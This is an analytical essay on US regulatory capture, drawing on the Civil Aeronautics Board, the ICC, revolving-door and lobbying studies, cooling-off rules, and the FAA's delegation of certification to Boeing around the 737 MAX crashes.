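The clearest US example is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which from 1938 decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. In forty years it admitted no new major airline. The board did not control airlines that flew only within California or Texas, and they charged much less for similar distances. This is good evidence that the board's policy hurt passengers and helped the established airlines. In 1975, a senior antitrust official told a Senate subcommittee that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the board's control over routes and fares.

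Even so, Carpenter and Moss say that proof of the airlines' role "remains elusive". Under the statute, the board had to develop the industry as well as regulate it, so officials may have protected the airlines because they thought that was their job. The case clearly meets the first two requirements, but it is less clear that it meets the third.

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) is a more doubtful case of capture, although people have accused it for longer. Critics most often cite an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to seek the ICC's abolition, predicting that as it aged it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". But the letter is only a prediction, and Olney may have had an interest in the matter.

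Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) offered much better evidence. ("Marasmus" means wasting away.) Before the First World War, the commission refused most of the railroads' requests to raise their rates. From 1924 to 1929, it kept freight rates at about 165% of their 1913 level, while wholesale prices were at about 140%. Wholesale prices fell by more than 30% between 1929 and 1932, but freight rates rose slightly. Huntington argued that the commission allowed this gap in return for the railroads' political support.

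However, in 1920 Congress had ordered the ICC to set rates that would give the railroads a "fair return" on their capital, so part of the change came from the statute. Wholesale prices are also a poor guide to what a railroad needs to charge. Much of the cost of track and stations stays the same when traffic falls, so each ton of freight costs more to carry in a depression.

Huntington's later figures also fit Peltzman's theory better than they fit complete capture. Between 1945 and 1950, freight rates rose by about 32% and wholesale prices by about 53%, which closed the gap between them. The ICC had favoured the railroads in the slump and, to some extent, their customers in the boom. It also did not always favour the railroads over other carriers. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, describes a case in which the ICC rejected lower railroad rates for petroleum, partly to protect competing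 truckers.

Huntington's best evidence concerns a 1935 law that put trucking under the ICC. In 1932 the commission had said that almost no one was asking for regulation to protect shippers from truckers' prices, and that the demand for regulation came chiefly from the railroads. They wanted minimum prices for trucks, not maximum ones. The ICC endorsed regulation anyway, and the railroads' representatives helped draft the bill. Farm groups opposed it, as did most industrial shippers and, at first, most truckers. The railroads clearly pushed for the law and had an obvious purpose, but Congress passed it, so it doesn't show that the railroads also controlled the commission's decisions on freight rates.

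### Whether insulation from the President keeps industry out

People who want independent commissions often argue that distance from the President also protects a regulator from industry. For example, a company could donate to the President's campaign, and the President could then threaten to dismiss a commissioner unless she drops a case against the company. That threat works only if the President can dismiss her.

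This argument holds only if much of the industry's influence comes through the President and the White House is easier for industry to influence than the agency is. It also requires that a commission free of the President's control not come to depend on the industry instead, and that removal protection be one of the more important safeguards.

Some influence clearly comes through the executive branch. Rachel Barkow explains in *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010) that Congress created the FTC partly to escape antitrust enforcement that was partisan and open to pressure. But most of the channels she describes do not involve the President, so removal protection does not address them. Companies can afford to watch an agency closely and challenge its decisions in court, which gives officials a reason to avoid fights with them. Companies also have information that the agency needs, and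 some officials hope to work for them later. Companies lobby the congressional committees that oversee the agency as well. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, recalled that members of Congress constantly threatened to cut its budget if it regulated aggressively.

Huntington argued that independence had pushed the ICC towards the railroads. Any agency needs political allies to keep its powers and its budget. Before the First World War, the ICC had the support of farmers, shippers and Presidents such as Theodore Roosevelt. In the 1920s, farmers had less political power, shippers had fewer complaints, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little interest in strict regulation. The commission therefore turned to the railroads, which defended its independence for decades and in 1937 helped defeat a plan to move it into an executive department.

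The railroads defended the ICC again in 1950, when President Truman proposed to give more authority at several commissions to chairs he would appoint. Railroad witnesses filled the hearings on the ICC plan, and the Senate rejected it by 66 votes to 13. Five days later, the Senate let an almost identical plan for the FTC stand. Huntington credited the railroads with saving the ICC. But the Senate also narrowly blocked the plan for the Federal Communications Commission on the same day it rejected the ICC plan, so railroad lobbying may not be the whole explanation.

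The ICC's history shows that an industry on good terms with its regulator may want to keep that regulator independent, but not that independence caused the good relationship. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, was part of the Interior Department, not an independent agency, yet after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill critics said it had served the oil companies.

Huntington wanted to split the ICC's regulatory work among three commissions, for rail, road and water transport, and put them under the Secretary of Commerce. A secretary with responsibilities to many industries would depend less on any one of them. In *The ICC Re-Examined*, Huntington later observed that his critic Williams had objected only to this proposal and had not defended the commission's existence. The proposal was the weakest part of Huntington's argument. By his own account, Presidents Harding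 and Coolidge didn't want strict regulation, so presidential control would probably not have made the ICC tougher in the 1920s.

Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, says the right structure depends on what an agency is supposed to be independent from. Barkow's article is about agencies that face a well-organized industry on one side and a scattered public on the other. She thinks five features are more useful to them than removal protection and a commission alone:

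- a secure source of money
- rules on who may be appointed and where officials may work afterwards
- the agency's relationship with other federal agencies
- its relationship with state officials
- political tools, such as the ability to publish information that attracts public attention, powerful allies, and advocates for the public inside the agency.

Barkow's main example of an agency that lacked other safeguards is the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It had several members and removal protection, but she considered it badly exposed to industry pressure. She also examined the newly created Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose later history counts against part of her argument. Its secure funding was little help once the President could replace its director at will, so removal protection mattered more than she suggested.

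The decline of the CFPB is not necessarily capture. Many lenders had fought the bureau for years and benefited when it closed investigations. But their motive doesn't show that they caused the decline, and the President had also promised voters less regulation.

Nicholas Bagley's *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow, argues that the design features she identifies may do little for an agency that an industry has already captured, because Congress rarely redesigns existing agencies. Politicians need enough information to recognize the capture and the will to address it.

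The legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz dispute the premise about the White House, arguing in The Regulatory Review's *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* that OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, is harder for industries to capture than a specialized agency. A company that deals with the same agency for decades can gain a lot by cultivating its officials. OIRA reviews rules on every subject, so the same effort gains the company less there. OIRA also asks other agencies for their views, and Presidents have traditionally chosen administrators for it who have few ties to interest groups. Finally, cost-benefit analysis counts effects on people who don't lobby. In the worked case, it would include the households' $2 billion even if none of them had written to the agency.

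This argument is good in theory but has weaknesses. The tradition of choosing administrators without industry ties is only a custom. Generalists may also depend more on what companies tell them, the problem Laffont and Tirole modelled. And a company with $200 million at stake can easily afford to lobby both the agency and OIRA.

The most serious weakness is that OIRA pays almost no attention to what agencies fail to do. If the five firms persuade the agency never to propose its rule, OIRA has nothing to review. Livermore and Revesz (2013) acknowledge this weakness in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction*, noting that special interests may want delay and weak rules as often as excessive regulation. They suggest that OIRA also examine rejected or unanswered petitions for new rules.

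Others are less hopeful about the White House. Bagley and Revesz (2006), in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, criticized the White House budget office, which includes OIRA, for keeping to its original mission of cutting the cost of regulation. Steinzor (2012) proposed ending White House review of individual rules. The 2025 order extended that review to independent commissions, so OIRA can now check their rules for industry influence too, but it still has no regular way to make the commissions act. Reviewing petitions would help only if the President let OIRA press for more regulation.

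## Evidence on industry jobs, lobbying and donations

To prove capture, a critic has to show what the industry did to change a regulator's decisions. Companies can legally try to influence those decisions by hiring officials, lobbying on draft rules, donating to the politicians who oversee an agency and funding charities that take their side.

### Why an industry job could make an official lenient or strict

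Many people move between jobs at regulators and jobs at the companies those regulators oversee, a pattern known as the revolving door. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) examined the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms. At more than half of the firms, at least one of these people had worked for an executive branch agency. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left office within the previous two years. Investors seem to value these hires. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that when a financial firm announced that it had hired a former regulator, its shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry.

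These findings show that former regulators are useful to companies, but they don't show how the prospect of an industry job affects officials while they are still in government. An official might go easy on a company in the hope that it will hire her, which economists call the rent-seeking or quid pro quo hypothesis. Or she might be strict to prove her skill, which they call the human capital hypothesis. For example, a law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who understand how the SEC wins, and an SEC lawyer can demonstrate that understanding by winning cases.

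The relative size of these effects should depend on what the future employer wants from the official. She has a reason to build up technical knowledge through tough cases if the employer wants that knowledge, but a reason to stay on good terms with everyone if it wants her contacts inside the agency.

Strict rules aren't always good for the public either. Under a variant called regulatory schooling, officials favour complicated rules because companies will later pay them to explain the rules.

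### Bank regulators and SEC lawyers

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected from a professional networking site the CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for US bank regulators. They tracked moves in and out of regulation from 1988 to 2013 and compared them with the number of severe enforcement orders, such as cease-and-desist orders, that each agency issued in each state and year.

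When enforcement was heavy, slightly more officials left for the private sector, and many more people joined the agencies. If officials earned their next jobs through leniency, fewer should have left. The pattern fits the schooling hypothesis better, since people would join to learn the new rules and leave once they could sell what they knew.

This test is weak, and Lucca and colleagues call it "admittedly naïve". They know how many people left an agency, but not how any of them had treated the bank that hired them. Enforcement also increases when banks are in trouble, which is when they most need people who can deal with regulators. A few officials could have traded favours for jobs without changing the totals.

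The study gives better evidence on how hard it is to keep good staff. The median stay was six years, but people with a postgraduate or law degree stayed about two years less than their colleagues. About 88% of those who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later.

In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers used three measures of how tough enforcement was: the damages the SEC collected, whether the Justice Department also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. They couldn't judge toughness by who won because 93% of the cases settled.

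SEC lawyers who left for private firms were at least as tough in enforcement as those who stayed, and those who joined firms specializing in SEC defence were clearly tougher. The 2014 draft of deHaan, Koh and colleagues' *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* compared lawyers by how often their future firms defended clients against the SEC. A future firm at the 75th percentile, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher chance of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher chance of a charge against the chief executive.

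On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or joined firms that already employed many former SEC lawyers. Contacts are probably worth more in both situations, so these exceptions fit the rent-seeking hypothesis.

Perhaps the best lawyers both win more and get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for experience and an Ivy League law degree. They also argue that this possibility matters little for policy, since the SEC gets tough enforcement from these lawyers either way.

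A more serious problem is that the study covers only cases the SEC decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could argue for dropping an investigation, and the SEC doesn't publish a list of the companies it investigated but didn't sue. The researchers looked for indirect evidence of this in cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to drop. If its lawyers usually showed leniency by not suing, the charges in those cases should have been more lenient. They were not, which is mildly reassuring.

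### Patent examiners and federal prosecutors

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) reports that an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000. The office prints the names of the examiner and the law firm on the cover sheet of its letters, so each knows who the other is.

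Tabakovic and Wollmann studied just over a million patent applications. Examiners who later became patent practitioners approved applications from their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than applications from other firms, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%.

This comparison is unusually good for two reasons. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. The researchers also compared each examiner's decisions on applications from the examiner's future employer with the same examiner's decisions on applications from other firms, which rules out the explanation that some examiners are lenient with everyone.

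An examiner might still have favoured a firm because she admired its work, and then joined it for the same reason. Several further results make that less likely:

- Examiners were also more lenient toward other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might equally well have found work.
- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and weaker in recessions.
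- Examiners who later left favoured firms near the university where they had studied, and they tended to find jobs in the same area. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such pattern.
- Other inventors cited the patents that went to future employers 21% to 27% less often, a sign that the inventions were less valuable.

The last result also helps answer the objection that these firms filed better applications. The study can't show whether anybody made a deal, because a shared understanding that examiners don't antagonize law firms would produce the same figures. It also can't show whether examiners who hope to leave work harder than others, which might make up for some of the bias.

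The best recent study with data on individual decisions is about prosecutors, who, like regulators, choose between a government salary and a private one. *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) links 1,053 federal prosecutors to 1,588 corporate cases from 2001 to mid-2025. Of these prosecutors, 460 went into private practice. A prosecutor with ten years' experience earns at most about $190,000, while an equity partner at a top law firm earns about $1.9 million.

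Miller and Curry counted a case as lenient if it ended without a guilty plea or a trial. About 30% of cases ended this way, compared with 37% of those handled by prosecutors who later left for private practice. Most of the difference came from agreements not to prosecute. The prosecutors who left also obtained fines about $28,500 smaller, though this result was less clear. Leniency was most evident when a large law firm represented the company. The rent-seeking hypothesis predicts this, because large firms are the most likely to hire departing prosecutors.

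The two authors don't claim that the prospect of a job caused the difference. Prosecutors' offices don't assign cases at random, and a prosecutor who was more sympathetic to business from the start might both settle more cases and want to leave. The results did not change when the authors controlled for how likely each prosecutor was to leave, estimated from details such as law school and year of qualification. This strengthens the case that job prospects had an effect, but it's hard to infer a person's sympathies from such details.

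### Officials who come from the industry

An official might also favour the firm she came from. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) looks for this bias among SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. According to Toynbee's article about the study, *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, reviewers who used to work for an accounting firm such as Deloitte were less likely to find errors in accounts that firm had audited. The bias faded as reviewers spent more years at the SEC.

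Toynbee stresses that these reviewers had no financial stake in the outcome. She attributes the bias to old professional identities and loyalties, which resembles what Kwak calls cultural capture. The bias may not meet the strict definition of capture, since there is no sign that the accounting firms planned it. Some reviewers may also have hoped to return to their old firm, a motive that would be hard to distinguish from loyalty. Toynbee mentions press reports of tax lawyers who left big accounting firms for the Treasury, wrote rules that helped their clients, then returned to their firms and were promoted.

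deHaan and colleagues found no such effect among SEC lawyers who had come from private firms, although they had fewer data on this point. The jobs are different, because a litigator opposes her old firm in court, whereas an accountant has to decide how closely to check her old firm's work.

### Why the results differ

The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different things. Lucca and his co-authors counted job moves across whole agencies, which can't reveal favours to particular banks. The SEC study covers only what happened after the agency had sued. Miller and Curry could observe agreements not to prosecute, where they found most of the leniency. If SEC lawyers also did favours before a case reached court, the SEC study and Miller and Curry's could both be right.

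But officials' incentives probably differ too. A patent examiner's future employer is the firm asking for her approval, which gains nothing from a refusal. An SEC lawyer's is a law firm that defends clients against the SEC. A tougher SEC makes that defense more valuable, and the clients pay any damages. The visibility of the decision also matters. The press covers large SEC cases, while hardly anyone notices one more patent, and examiners' supervisors often approve decisions without much checking.

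So the risk of leniency should be greatest when an official decides routine, little-noticed requests from a company that might hire her. Inspections and licences often fit this description better than lawsuits do. Commissioners' votes are more visible, but they can also favour industry. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Jeffrey Cohen that found that Federal Communications Commissioners who went on to work in the industry had supported it more in their final year in office.

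### What cooling-off rules do

A cooling-off rule restricts what officials may do for some time after they change jobs. The United States has had such laws since at least the late 1800s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. The main federal one today is section 207 of the criminal code. For one year, a former senior official may not contact her old agency to influence it on any matter, and she can go to prison for up to five years if she does. The section also permanently bars officials from representing a company in a specific case they handled in government.

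Section 207 restricts lobbying by former officials, but it allows them to join a regulated company the day after they leave government and advise colleagues who lobby. Senior bank examiners face a stricter rule. For a year after they leave, they cannot accept any pay from a bank they examined.

Presidents have often added longer bans through ethics pledges that appointees must sign, but President Trump has not issued a pledge in his second term. Shaw (2026) reported in July that several people who had recently left the White House were already lobbying the offices they came from. A five-month-old natural gas company was paying $380,000 a quarter for a lobbyist who had run oil and gas leasing policy at the Interior Department until that spring.

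The one-year ban applies only to employees whose basic pay reaches a threshold, which gave economists a way to measure how much officials care about their next job. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses pay records for the whole civilian federal workforce from 2004 to 2021. Crossing the threshold has no known effect other than triggering the restrictions. If officials didn't care about the restrictions, salaries should not be unusually common just below the threshold.

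Thirty-five agencies had such a cluster. About 31% of their staff responded to the threshold, giving up about $11,000 in pay on average, often by turning down promotions or accepting smaller raises. SEC staff were exempt from the ban until 2013, and the cluster there appeared only after the exemption ended. This is strong evidence that many officials protect their prospects for outside jobs while still in office.

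Those officials may also go easy on industry, but this is less certain. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that agencies with clusters had 51% fewer regulations involving paperwork and were 24.5% less likely to make progress on new rules. But those agencies include the National Institutes of Health, which mainly awards research grants. The economists controlled for many differences between agencies, but acknowledge that whatever makes staff protect their outside job prospects could also explain the lighter regulation.

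The same agencies tended to be free from White House review and able to bring their own lawsuits, two of the features Selin used to measure independence from politicians. Companies may pay more for people who have held that much power. If so, an agency that is more independent of the President needs stronger rules about the jobs its staff take next.

### What the rules cost in recruitment

Cooling-off rules make a government job less attractive to people who plan to leave it later. If the SEC stopped its lawyers from leaving for private-sector jobs, it would probably have to pay higher salaries or accept weaker lawyers. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn that their findings alone don't justify restricting examiners' careers.

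Kalmenovitz and his co-authors used their pay data to simulate changes to the one-year ban. In the 2023 draft, abolishing it would increase recruitment by 0.1% and the distortion from leniency by 1.3%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research, reports that recruitment would rise by 0.07% and leniency by almost 3%, and that tightening the restrictions would reduce recruitment by about 0.14%. The differences suggest that the estimate of leniency is fragile, but both versions put the effect on recruitment close to zero.

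That result may not hold for much stricter rules, because the 0.14% comes from simulating one tightening of the rules across the whole federal workforce. An outright ban on industry jobs could deter far more people, especially in a field where the government needs a few specialists and most of them expect to spend their careers in industry.

A pay threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found this behaviour among congressional staff, who face a one-year lobbying ban if they earn at least 75% of a member's salary. A longer ban would give officials a stronger reason to stay below the threshold. Congress could prevent this by applying the ban to everyone who makes certain kinds of decisions, whatever their pay.

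Rules for people who join from industry instead keep them away from their former employer's business for a time. The bias among SEC reviewers lasted for years, so one of the study's authors told the McCombs School of Business, in *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, that a period longer than one year could improve reviews. Toynbee pointed out that the SEC has limited staff, and each such rule leaves fewer people to do the work. A large agency can usually reassign a file more easily than a small one.

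### How companies enter the writing of a rule

Companies can take part at every stage of a new rule. While the agency is deciding whether to regulate and preparing a draft, they can petition it, supply data, sit on advisory committees and meet its staff. If the agency drops the idea at this stage, it may never publish anything about it. Companies can also lobby OIRA during its review and comment on the published proposal, often within a period of 30 to 60 days. The agency must respond to significant comments, and opponents of the final rule can sue or ask Congress to overturn it.

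Courts may reject a final rule that differs too much from the proposed rule, because the public had no chance to comment on the new version. A company that wants a major change is therefore better off asking for it before the agency publishes the proposal, when few outsiders are watching.

Most research on lobbying of agencies concerns public comments on proposed rules, because agencies publish the comments. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters asked for with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Agencies tended to move rules in the direction business wanted, but did not appear to do the same for other groups.

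The study found an association between business comments and rule changes, but it doesn't show that the changes were bad, since companies may have given the agency better information about costs. It also can't count rules that an agency never proposed or had already weakened in the draft, so it could understate business influence as easily as overstate it.

Brian Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, combined share prices with the Federal Reserve's disclosed records of its meetings with outsiders about the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He found that firms that had met the Federal Reserve before it proposed a rule tended to do better on the stock market when the proposal came out.

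Share prices are a helpful measure because investors have money at stake and don't need to agree on what the public interest requires. But they show only that the draft was better for those firms than investors had expected. The firms may have persuaded the staff with good evidence, or firms with the best prospects may have been more likely to ask for a meeting. Many agencies keep no comparable public record, so it's hard to know whether the result holds elsewhere.

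Former officials may help companies to get such meetings. Miller and Curry cite research finding that firms employing former executive branch officials had better access to policymakers at agencies including the SEC. They also cite a study which found that congressional staff who became lobbyists lost 24% of their revenue when their former boss left office, so clients were evidently paying for the connection as well as the expertise.

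### Donations to charities

A regulator may discount what a company says about its own costs, but give more weight to a charity that seems to have no stake in the matter. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, tested whether companies exploit this. They matched grants from corporate foundations with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 and found three patterns:

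- Soon after a company gave money to a charity, the charity became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company.
- Its comments resembled the company's more closely than other charities' comments did.
- When a company's grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments.

Companies tend to give to charities that already agree with them, but this does not fully explain the timing of the grants. A grant may also simply give a sympathetic charity the money to express its views. The third pattern is harder to interpret because an agency can discuss an argument at length and still reject it. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies amplify their views through charities than of how often they get the outcome they want.

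This form of influence may be large. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand et al., 2020) estimates that 6.3% of giving by large companies' foundations may be politically motivated. That is about two and a half times what the companies' political action committees give to candidates. Unlike those contributions, the grants are hard to trace, and a regulator reading a charity's comment usually cannot tell who funds the charity. An agency could reduce the problem with little effort by requiring commenters to disclose their funding from companies that the rule affects.

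### Donations and enforcement

Political donations go to politicians, not regulators, but they could still influence a regulator that fears trouble with Congress. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that a company's political spending shows an agency how hard the company is prepared to fight, even if nobody makes a threat. An agency that expects a difficult fight inspects the company less, which lets the company comply less.

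Gordon and Hafer tested this with data on 63 privately operated nuclear power plants. They found strong evidence for their main prediction, that the NRC would monitor the biggest political spenders less even though those companies complied less. They found mixed evidence for a second prediction, that companies with publicly known problems would cut their political spending.

The pattern fits the study's theory, but other differences between the companies could contribute to it. Inspectors also find fewer violations when they look less often, which makes compliance hard to measure. The study doesn't show whether fewer inspections made any plant more dangerous. It does suggest that protecting commissioners from dismissal by the President didn't protect the NRC from this kind of pressure, since its members had that protection at the time.

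Maria Correia (2014), in *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement*, found something similar at the SEC. Companies with long-standing political connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. The association with lenient treatment was stronger for donations to politicians who were well placed to put pressure on the SEC and for payments to lobbyists who had once worked there.

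These differences between recipients are the most persuasive part of the study. If connected companies were just better behaved, it shouldn't matter much which politicians they gave to. But companies choose their donations and lobbyists, and those that expect trouble with the SEC may choose differently. Correia also couldn't observe every violation, so she couldn't be certain that connected and unconnected companies had broken the rules equally often. The SEC depends on Congress for its budget, which makes political pressure a plausible explanation, but not the only one.

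The table gives the best evidence for each channel. The confidence ratings are judgements about whether the channel changes official decisions, not about whether those changes harm the public.

| Channel | Best evidence | Size of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope of a job with a firm that needs the official's approval | Tabakovic and Wollmann | Approval rate 8.5 to 11.9 points higher for future employers | High for patents, moderate elsewhere |
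| Hope of a job with a law firm on the other side | Miller and Curry; deHaan and colleagues | 37% lenient outcomes against 30% for prosecutors; tougher results for SEC lawyers | Low, because the results conflict |
| Loyalty to a former employer | Kubic and colleagues | Reviewers miss more errors, but less so over time | Moderate |
| Public comments | Yackee and Yackee | Rules move towards business requests; no single comparable figure | Moderate |
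| Private meetings | Libgober | Better share returns when a draft appears | Low to moderate |
| Grants to charities | Bertrand and colleagues | Grantees comment more often and sound more like the donor | High for the comments, low for final rules |
| Political donations and lobbying | Correia; Gordon and Hafer | Less monitoring, fewer enforcement actions and lower penalties | Moderate |

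## Inspectors and auditors paid by the company they check

Under delegated certification, a regulator authorizes a company's employees to approve the company's own products. Under third-party auditing, the company hires an outside firm to examine it and report the results. Both arrangements save the government money, but they also make the inspector's or auditor's income depend on the company.

### Why regulators delegate

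The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every US-made aircraft, and for more than fifty years it has let manufacturers' employees do part of the work. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than outsiders do, and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to match them. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers and technical project managers, while the Boeing unit that acted for the FAA had 1,500.

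Delegation also means that manufacturers don't have to wait for a government engineer to check each routine item, and the FAA can move its own people to riskier work. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

In 2005 the FAA gave manufacturers more authority through its Organization Designation Authorization program. A company in the program sets up a unit of "authorized representatives", who legally act for the FAA but remain the company's employees. At Boeing, other engineers give the representatives data, the representatives decide whether a design meets the rules, and the FAA supervises them. A representative who refuses an approval may delay a project that her managers want to finish.

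Delegation doesn't always lead to disaster. The FAA delegated work throughout the twenty years before 2018. Over that period, US airline deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95%, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one.

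The FAA approved the design in March 2017. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The software repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The most detailed inquiry is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. It describes several points at which Boeing or its representatives could have alerted the FAA:

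- In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.
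- In 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.
- In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.
- In June 2016, a representative raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor data after a test flight. His colleagues discounted them, and he did not take them to the FAA.

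Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines, which had 200 aircraft on firm order, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft.

The FAA also overlooked information it had. Its test pilots knew about the redesign by the summer of 2016, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings to other FAA staff but played down its importance. As Gates explains, the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify which changes to an older model were significant. Boeing didn't list MCAS, so the FAA paid it little attention. FAA engineers did not fully understand the software until after the first crash. They then concluded in a report that an independent reviewer could not have understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing that report when the second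 aircraft crashed.

### What the inquiries found

Much of this was within the rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The House staff acknowledged that not every failure to inform the FAA broke FAA regulations. A representative could know that a test had ended in simulated catastrophe without having a duty to report it.

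The inspector general found that Boeing's unit was not set up to make its members "adequately independent". Managers had pressed some of them to approve work without enough time to review it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House staff called the FAA's conduct regulatory capture. The 2013 minutes are unusually direct evidence of what Boeing intended, but they show a company keeping its regulator poorly informed, which is not the same as capture. The better evidence of capture is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of the FAA's aircraft certification staff thought that outside influence on the agency was excessive and affected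 safety. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, under a Republican chairman, also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. These findings make capture plausible, though managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule specialists.

It's less clear that the FAA would have caught the flaw if it had delegated nothing, because its own engineers would still have depended on Boeing's description of the software. But some of Boeing's representatives noticed the danger. If they had worked for the FAA, their concerns would have gone to an FAA manager instead of a Boeing one.

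The FAA is an executive agency within the Department of Transportation, and no statute protects its administrator from dismissal, so the MAX case is not evidence that commissions fail. But making the FAA a commission would not have fixed the problem, because five commissioners with secure jobs would have had the same 47 people overseeing Boeing and the same need for its data.

### What changed after the crashes

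Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA which systems can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command and how those systems might fail. The FAA must approve the employees whom a manufacturer selects as representatives, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with their work. Before delegating approval of critical design features, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

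The disclosure rule directly covers information like the test pilot's ten-second response time. The other provisions reduce the pressure on representatives, but Boeing still employs them. The inspector general's page on the 2021 audit still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to existing models, which is how MCAS entered passenger service.

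The FAA also took back some of Boeing's authority, though not the part that had failed. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. Checking finished aircraft more carefully would not have caught the flaw in MCAS, because it was in the approved design. The FAA withdrew the same power for the 787 in 2022, after production defects. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, points out that the agency never revoked the rest of Boeing's delegated authority.

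According to the blog, FAA officials tried to return the certificates to Boeing in 2023, and the inspector general found that for the 787 they had relied on only three inspections. The attempt stopped in January 2024 because a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* reported that by May 2025 the FAA had seen improvement in most areas it had reviewed and had renewed Boeing's delegation for three years.

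From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) said eight months of data showed comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, it returned to Boeing the power to issue certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA still inspects the production line, and in 2025 it said delegation would free inspectors to observe critical stages of assembly.

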